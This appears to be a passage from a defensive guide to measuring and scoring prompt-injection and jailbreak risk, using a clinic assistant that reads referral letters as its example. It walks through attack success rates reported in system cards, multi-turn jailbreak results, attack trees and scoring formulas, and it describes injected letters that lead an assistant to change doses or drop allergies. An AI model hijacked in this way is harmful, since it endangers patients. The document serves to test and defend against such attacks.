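A test in which every attack fails only puts an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n. A tester who sees no successes in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a success. One success in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

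The limit depends on what counts as a trial, which is hard to decide. Shade's coding test of Opus 4.6 had 200 attempts at each of 40 goals, or 8,000 in all. If all the attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.04%. But if each goal counts as one trial, as each environment does in Anthropic's browser test, the limit is about 7% of goals. The larger figure is safer for a company whose tasks differ from those in the test.

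The calculation also applies only to the attacker used in the test. The old version of Shade achieved none of its goals against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface with extended reasoning. If there were 14 goals, the upper limit on its success rate was about 19%. That limit was correct for the old version, but the stronger version reached 78.6%.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model never attacked the decoy systems OpenAI had planted near some very hard security problems. OpenAI similarly cautions that the test covered only two decoys in an unusual setting, so the result does not show that the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

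### Why system cards disagree

The published results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a score depends on the test.

| Test | Attempts | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | Single | Resistance score of 1.000 out of 1 |
| Known attacks through search and function calls | Single | Resistance score of 0.910 out of 1 |
| GPT-Red's direct attacks | Average per attempt | 0.05% succeeded |
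| GPT-Red's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% succeeded |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks | One | 3.1% succeeded |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks | Up to 15 | 20.0% chance of a success |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 | 27.0% chance of a success |

None of these figures is the probability of a breach in real use, as TechRepublic notes of the GPT-Red figures. The last two rows are the easiest to misread because both cards describe an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts. Anthropic's 20.0% is based on attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's 27.0% is based on a larger set that also included attacks from April. Both sets grew out of the kind of competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, but the later attacks may have been better, which could explain OpenAI's higher rate.

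The two companies may also have used different safeguards. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested its rivals' models in their public versions, which may include such safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. The choice of attacks can also favour some models over others. Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable with the rest, because the competition that produced the attacks had targeted that model.

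Opus 5 probably resisted these attacks better than Astra, but by a smaller margin than the roughly fourfold difference between the rates in their cards, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra. Sol appears in both cards, so comparing each model with Sol is fairer. Opus 5's rate is 90% below Sol's on Anthropic's set, and Astra's is 69% below Sol's on OpenAI's. This comparison still assumes that the extra attacks affected all three models equally. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1, which it calls its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

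OpenAI's smaller models, Luna and Terra, were easier to attack than Sol in Anthropic's test, which gives a buyer a reason to prefer Sol. The success rate within 15 attempts was 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. GPT-Red's indirect attacks, by contrast, worked slightly less often on Luna than on Sol. But OpenAI had trained the whole family against GPT-Red, so outside attacks are probably a better guide to how the three compare, unless the public versions had different safeguards.

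Developers now publish more about how well their models resist attack. In February 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave attack success rates by setting and number of attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave only benchmark scores and Google's card for Gemini 3 reported only improvements over earlier models. By September, OpenAI was also reporting results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. But a June comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic and OpenAI still used different injection tests, so a buyer choosing between two products will learn more by running the same attacks on both.

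### One message or a whole conversation

A user trying to jailbreak a chatbot can respond to a refusal by rewording the request or splitting it into parts. Conley and Chang compared this approach with single prompts on 15 commercial models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks in conversations across all the models. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
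|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Single-message attacks succeeded almost equally often on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but attacks in conversations succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Switching on Grok's reasoning halved the success rate of attacks in conversations, so an operator who changes this setting to save money or time should repeat the test.

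The result for Nova 2 Lite looks odd because an attacker could start a conversation with the message that works by itself. The likely explanation is that Conley and Chang used different attacks in the two tests, so the gaps reflect the choice of attacks as well as the number of messages. VentureBeat reported another firm's test in which jailbreaks in conversations succeeded 78.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, compared with 23.50% in Cisco's test.

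The two decimal places also overstate the precision of the conversation rates. Each model faced about 466 attacks across about 97 conversations. GPT-5.4's 24.68% has a margin of error of about four percentage points if the attacks were independent, but the margin could be as large as nine points if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would have.

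Both single-turn and multi-turn tests are relevant to a patient chatbot, since a patient can keep asking. For an assistant that reads referral letters, single injections are more realistic because a letter allows no back-and-forth. But if the assistant keeps a memory, an attacker could spread instructions over several letters, so the assessor should include a few such sequences.

### Test suites and their limits for clinical use

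Assessors can build on existing tests. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and a partner company released in 2024, has 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. It combines these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's, so an agent cannot get a good overall result by refusing to do anything.

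Nasr and colleagues' results show that AgentDojo's original attacks are now a weak test. But the researchers used AgentDojo's tasks for their adaptive attacks, so its simulated environment is still useful with a better attacker.

Meta's CyberSecEval test suite began in 2023 with tests of whether models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. Later versions added other security tests, including prompt injections in text and images. The suite can help a company compare models for a coding tool. But its injection tests mostly check a model's reply to a prompt, so they predict poorly what an agent with access to a mailbox would do.

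Neither suite is enough for a hospital. AgentDojo's checks work well for actions that leave a trace, such as a payment or an email, but a summary that omits an allergy may change nothing in the system. Both suites mainly use injections that contain commands, while the notes that misled models in Sakib and colleagues' study often contained only arguments for the wrong diagnosis. Neither suite includes clinicians' ratings of how badly an altered answer could hurt a patient, or a measure of whether a doctor would notice the change.

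Medical benchmarks do not fill this gap. OpenAI's card for Astra includes HealthBench, which grades the quality and safety of health advice, and a test in which simulated users put pressure on the model in long conversations about mental health. The card's descriptions of these tests do not mention an outsider planting text in a patient's record. The simulated records in Chen and colleagues' tests and the poisoned guidelines in MPIB are closer to what a hospital needs, but they cannot include that hospital's letter formats, permissions or allergy checks.

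A hospital can borrow AgentDojo's structure and write its own cases. Each case needs an invented patient, a normal letter and a copy containing an attack. A program can compare the runs on the two letters for changed orders, recipients, doses and allergies, and clinicians can grade the differences. The hospital can start by asking a testing firm for attacks that have beaten strong models, since NIST notes that these are particularly likely to work on weaker ones. The firm should then adapt them to the hospital's defences.

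With 60 invented patients and five attacker goals for each, the hospital would have 300 test cases. If every attack failed and the cases were independent, this attacker's success rate would be below about 1%. That upper limit would rise to about 5% if attacks on the same patient tended to fail together.

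## Scoring the risks and deciding on release

After testing its assistant, a clinic has a diagram of attack paths and a list of attack success rates. It must then decide which path to close first and whether to release the assistant. Scoring systems can help with the first decision, but they are a poor basis for the second because similar attacks can score High in one system and Low in another.

### Scoring a path with CVSS

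Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi use it to score whole attack paths through a typical healthcare assistant. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw the system and mark where data passes between parts that do not fully trust each other. The parts here are a web application, the patient records, the language model, outside resources such as translators, and the software that coordinates them.
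2. Build the kind of tree described earlier, called an attack-defence tree, for each of the attacker's goals, which are to change medical care, leak patient records or block access to them.
3. Match each step to a published software flaw that works in a similar way, and copy that flaw's CVSS ratings.
4. Combine the steps. If the attacker can choose between several ways in, use the highest score, because the attacker will pick the easiest. If the attacker must complete several steps, use the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack.

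The ratings produce an exploitability score, E, which is higher for easier attacks:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it measures | Weights in CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must get | 0.85 over the internet, 0.62 from a neighbouring network, 0.55 on the machine, 0.2 by touching it |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | 0.77 if not, 0.44 if so |
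| PR, privileges required | What account the attacker needs first | 0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary one, 0.27 for an administrator's |
| UI, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user must do something | 0.85 if not, 0.62 if so |

An attack over the internet that needs no special conditions, no account and no action by a user gets the maximum score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

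One path in the healthcare case uses prompt injection to change a patient's care. The attacker must first gain control of the model's input, and the attack tree lists five ways to do so.

| Way in | E without defences | Defence | E with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 | Stronger login and short sessions | 0.71 |
| Infect a user's computer | 3.89 | Sessions tied to approved devices | 1.62 |
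| Misuse one's own account | 2.84 | Narrower roles | 1.23 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | Keys with fewer permissions | 0.90 |
| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 | Stricter encryption checks | 1.62 |

Without defences, the easiest way in scores 3.89. Four of the five ways in need no special conditions, so the method assumes the injection itself needs none and also scores it 3.89. The path's score is the lower of the two, which is 3.89.

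The method then adds the harm, which CVSS rates separately for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Here only integrity is affected, with a weight of 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding this brings the total to 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5, a High rating.

Nagaraja and Bahsi recalculate the score to compare defences:

| Defence added | E for the path | Final score |
|---|---|---|
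| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Sessions tied to approved devices | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Defences on all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Cleaning up inputs and separating data from instructions | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Defences on all five ways in, plus human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The comparison shows why fixing only the easiest way in helps little, because the attacker moves to the next easiest. It also includes cost, on a scale from 1 to 4. Human approval gets a 4 because it needs staff for as long as the tool runs.

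### Where the healthcare score goes wrong

The tree leaves out the clinic's main worry, a referral letter containing hidden instructions. An attacker who sends one needs no stolen password or infected computer. If the clinic secured all five ways in, its score would fall from 7.5 to 5.3, but the letter would still work.

Adding the letter as a sixth way in does not fully solve the problem. The letter scores 3.89, and none of the five defences changes that. But three of the six ways in would now need special conditions, and the method treats a tie as a majority. This would lower the injection's score to 2.22 and the final score to 5.9, although the letter is no harder to use. An assessor should give the letter its own path, which keeps the final score at 7.5.

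Once one layer of defence has become the hardest step for an attacker, adding a second does not improve the method's score, so human approval makes no difference in the table. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid duplicating defences, though they still recommend approval as a last resort. But a second layer can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks that work only sometimes. If a filter stops 90% of injections and reviewers catch 80% of the rest, 2% get through instead of 10%.

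The lower score for separating data from instructions is also a judgement, because nobody tested the defence with attacks before scoring it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against a defence of this kind.

### Scores for attacks that succeed only sometimes

CVSS suits a flaw that behaves the same way every time, such as a program that pastes a visitor's text into a database command. A prompt injection may fail 99 times and work on the next attempt, but the CVSS formula has no direct input for a success rate.

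The closest factor is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Changing it from low to high divides the exploitability score by 1.75. In Anthropic's browser tests, safeguards cut the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, a nearly 400-fold reduction. If an assessor recorded that reduction as high attack complexity, the healthcare path's score would fall only from 7.5 to 5.9.

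An assessor would also struggle to choose between the two values, because the attack looks difficult or easy depending on how many attempts the attacker makes. For the early Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reports success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. These figures predate the grading correction.

With so few possible values, many different attacks get the same score. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* lists 15 attack branches, and 13 of them score 7.5. The researchers say the scores are mainly for comparing defences, and that equal scores do not mean equal risks. That use is reasonable, but the clinic still has no ranking of its undefended paths.

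The impact score has the same problem. All three goals get 3.60, so a fatal prescription counts the same as a leaked record or a delay in opening one. A companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), instead rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It bases likelihood on the most plausible path, considering the technical skill and knowledge of the hospital's procedures that path requires.

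On this scale, a missing allergy that could seriously harm one patient has an impact of 4. If the clinic thinks the attack is possible with moderate effort, its likelihood is 3 and its score is 12. A false appointment that harms nobody might have a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 1, for a score of 4. But a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) scores the same as an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1), so the clinic should record the likelihood and impact as well as the score. It also needs to write its own impact descriptions for privacy, because the scale mostly describes clinical harm.

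Other studies show how much the choice of scoring system matters. *SkillVetBench* (2026) applied CVSS 4.0 to malicious add-ons for agents. Those that used prompt injection averaged 3.57 and those that exposed data averaged 1.84, both in the Low band. It scored individual add-ons rather than a path ending in harm to a patient, which may explain much of the difference from 7.5. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same attacks with CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's older Risk Rating method, which also considers the attacker's skill. One attack was Medium under CVSS but Low under OWASP's method.

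### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has since designed a score for agents that starts from CVSS 4.0. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March. The assessor rates ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools and long-term memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is then:

Score = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the flaw's CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten ratings. T is 1 if criminals already use the attack, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no defences, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

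In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually talks an agent into changing its goal. The attack scores only 2.1 on CVSS because it takes skill and a long conversation and does limited damage. The agent's features add up to 6.5, which raises the score to 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1. When most of a score comes from the agent's features, OWASP recommends reducing its autonomy, tools or memory before trying to patch the flaw. This is good advice for a clinic that cannot retrain its vendor's model.

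OWASP recognises that assessors must consider probability when agents are unpredictable, but its formula does not include a measured success rate. The score instead depends heavily on M, the multiplier for defences. If an assessor rates the defences as strong, M is 0.67, which lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, or Medium. OWASP calls this value provisional and expects proof that the defences work.

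Developers should show that defences work by testing the system with and without them. When Anthropic attacked its Chrome extension running Opus 4.5, the older safeguards cut the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones cut it to 1.4%. A form that only records whether safeguards are present would not distinguish the two versions.

OWASP also warns against averaging scores or ranking findings by small differences within a band. Its scores put findings in order, but the gap between 5 and 6 may not represent the same difference in harm as the gap between 9 and 10.

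### The LLM Scalability Risk Index

The LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) does use a measured attack success rate. Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, proposed it in February for systems that handle large numbers of requests. Despite its name, a higher value means that the system is more ready for release:

LSRI = Φ × (1 − Σ wᵢfᵢ)

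Each fᵢ is a risk score from 0 to 1 for a practical matter: response time, capacity, regulation, model size, update frequency or cost. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are equal unless the user changes them. The multiplier Φ represents security:

Φ = Π max(0, 1 − αⱼEⱼ)

Eⱼ is the measured rate of one kind of security failure, such as successful injections, and αⱼ sets how heavily it counts. Π multiplies the results for all the kinds of failure, so a bad enough result for one reduces the whole index to zero.

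The choice of α can decide the outcome. If 2% of injections succeed and there are no other failures, Φ is 0.98 with α = 1, 0.8 with α = 10 and 0 with α = 50. Φ reaches zero when E = 1/α, so α in effect sets the failure rate the operator considers intolerable. An operator that would never accept a rate of 0.5% should set α to 200.

Ahi and colleagues implicitly use α = 1 in their worked example, where a 24% injection rate gives Φ = 0.76. Multiplying this by 0.53, the system's combined practical score, gives a final score of about 0.40, which they call risky. But the score is low mostly because of poor compliance, high cost and infrequent updates. Their other example, a fast and mostly compliant system, would score about 0.60 with the same 24% injection rate, which is higher than the 0.53 the first system would score if no attack ever succeeded.

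The number of attempts also affects Φ. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate on Anthropic's Gray Swan test was 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. With α = 10, Φ is 0.69 at the first rate and zero at the second.

The default settings suit an app store that scans software, with a capacity target of a million requests a day, so a clinic that handles 200 letters a day would get almost the maximum risk score for capacity. Any model with more than 20 billion parameters gets the maximum score for size. That threshold reflects hardware limits, not how easily an attacker can hijack the model.

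Ahi and colleagues say the index compares systems under stress and is not calibrated to estimate the probability of real incidents. A clinic could use it to compare versions of one product, but a score of 0.78 does not mean a 78% chance that the product is safe.

### From a test result to a risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a model's test results cannot show how much risk the model creates. A risk assessment must also estimate how often people will misuse the model's abilities and how much harm will result. Their paper covers criminals who use models to prepare attacks, not attackers who hijack someone else's tool.

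Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests for help with common steps in a cyberattack, worded so that the purpose was not obvious. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of them and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the help sped up known techniques but did not let complete beginners carry out whole attacks.

They also point to phishing. Models could write convincing emails by 2023, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing that year, perhaps because writing the email was never the hard part.

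One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. Later events support this. Criminals have used AI to develop a working attack on a previously unknown flaw, and the strongest models are far more capable than those in the study. The moderate rating is therefore out of date, although the reasoning behind it still holds.

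The same reasoning applies to hijacking. Its frequency depends on both the attack success rate and the number of malicious documents that reach the tool, as in the earlier exposure calculation. The success rate also doesn't measure harm. Attackers might succeed equally often at making an assistant book a false appointment and at making it change a dose, even though changing a dose could do more harm.

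### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

By mid-2026, the best models resisted prompt injections well enough to reopen the question of what is safe to release. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison, called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that the model, with safeguards, got a perfect score in Anthropic's browser tests.

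The security expert Bruce Schneier is more cautious. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he says that preventing these attacks is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific ones. He cites Gray Swan's test, in which the success rate of attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. One reader objected that the impossibility claim might not apply to models with a different design, which remains an open question.

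*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) discusses another encouraging result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison agrees that training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against releasing any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

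The numbers support his caution. Even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.05%. At a rate of 0.05%, a tool that faced ten attempts a day would suffer almost two successful attacks a year.

The main argument against Willison's position is that withholding a tool can also do harm. Clerks already send records to the wrong address, and tired doctors overlook allergies. If an assistant prevented more of these mistakes than attackers caused through it, patients would be better off with it. But showing this would require measuring the assistant against current practice, and an average can hide the chance that one attack affects every patient whose letter the assistant reads.

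Schneier's and Willison's views are compatible. Lower attack success rates justify releasing more functions whose mistakes an operator can correct, but they are a much weaker reason to release functions whose worst mistakes are permanent, because no test can show that the rate is zero.

### A rule for release

An operator can apply this distinction to each path separately, without having to approve or reject the whole product:

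1. Identify the worst effect an attack could complete. If it is serious and irreversible, release the function only if an independent boundary prevents that effect even after the attacker has hijacked the model.
2. For the other paths, estimate the number of successful attacks a year, using the upper limit from testing instead of the observed rate. Multiply it by the cost of detecting and repairing each one.
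3. Compare the result with a limit that the organisation set before it saw the test results. If the result is too high, remove a tool or narrow its permissions, then test again.
4. Have a named person accept the remaining risk and set a date for the next review.

Suppose the clinic's assistant reads 50,000 letters a year and one in 10,000 contains an injection, or five attempts a year. If all 300 of the clinic's test attacks failed, the upper limit of about 1% means at most one success every 20 years on average. The more cautious limit of 5%, which treats each patient as one trial, means at most one every four years. The number of letters and the share with injections are invented, so the clinic should also repeat the calculation with much higher values.

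One success every four years would be tolerable for a false appointment but not for a fatal dose.

| What a malicious letter could do | Severity | Can the clinic undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a false appointment | Minor | Yes | Release, with a daily check of new bookings |
| Email a record to a stranger | Serious | No | Release only if the mail server blocks outside addresses |
| Leave an allergy out of a summary | Possibly fatal | Only before treatment | Release only if ordinary software shows the allergy list and blocks conflicting prescriptions |
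| Change a dose in the patient record | Possibly fatal | Only before treatment | Do not release, and give the assistant read-only access |

The allergy checks do not protect against every altered summary. A persuasive false diagnosis could still mislead a doctor, and no simple software check would catch it. The clinic should not count human approval as a boundary until it has measured how many planted errors its doctors catch. At least until then, it should limit summaries to cases in which the doctor also reads the letter.

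The same rule leads to different decisions for other tools. A search assistant that only answers questions can usually correct a bad product recommendation, but an AI browser should not be able to make a bank transfer that the bank cannot reverse. A coding agent can edit a separate copy of a project because programmers can restore the old version. Publishing a package is harder to undo because customers may install it within minutes.

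Larger organisations may want a formal approval process. OWASP suggests that a senior board decide which kinds of agents to allow, while a smaller committee rates each one as high, moderate or low risk. Agents rated high risk would need more testing and a further approval before release. In a small clinic, one person may have to do both jobs, but it should not be the person pushing for the tool's release.

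### When to reopen the assessment

OWASP recommends a new assessment after a major change to the system or to known threats, as well as at regular intervals. For the tools covered here, an operator should reopen the decision when:

- the vendor changes the model, its reasoning limit or its safeguards;
- someone adds a tool, data source, memory store or second agent, or an existing connector changes what it can do;
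- use grows beyond the number of documents or users in the original estimate;
- researchers publish a new kind of attack or a much stronger automated attacker;
- an attack or near miss affects the tool, or another product that runs on the same model;
- a law or contract changes what the operator must protect.

A stronger attacker can be a reason to reverse a decision even if the product has not changed. For example, a clinic that had accepted GPT-5.1 because human attackers rarely hijacked it would need to reconsider after seeing GPT-Red's results.

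The new assessment can start with the paths the change affects, but it should also cover combinations of tools. If an incident prompted the review, the operator should switch off the affected function until the review is complete. It can do this quickly only if it has built a separate switch for each permission, so that a clinic can stop the assistant from sending email without losing access to its letters.
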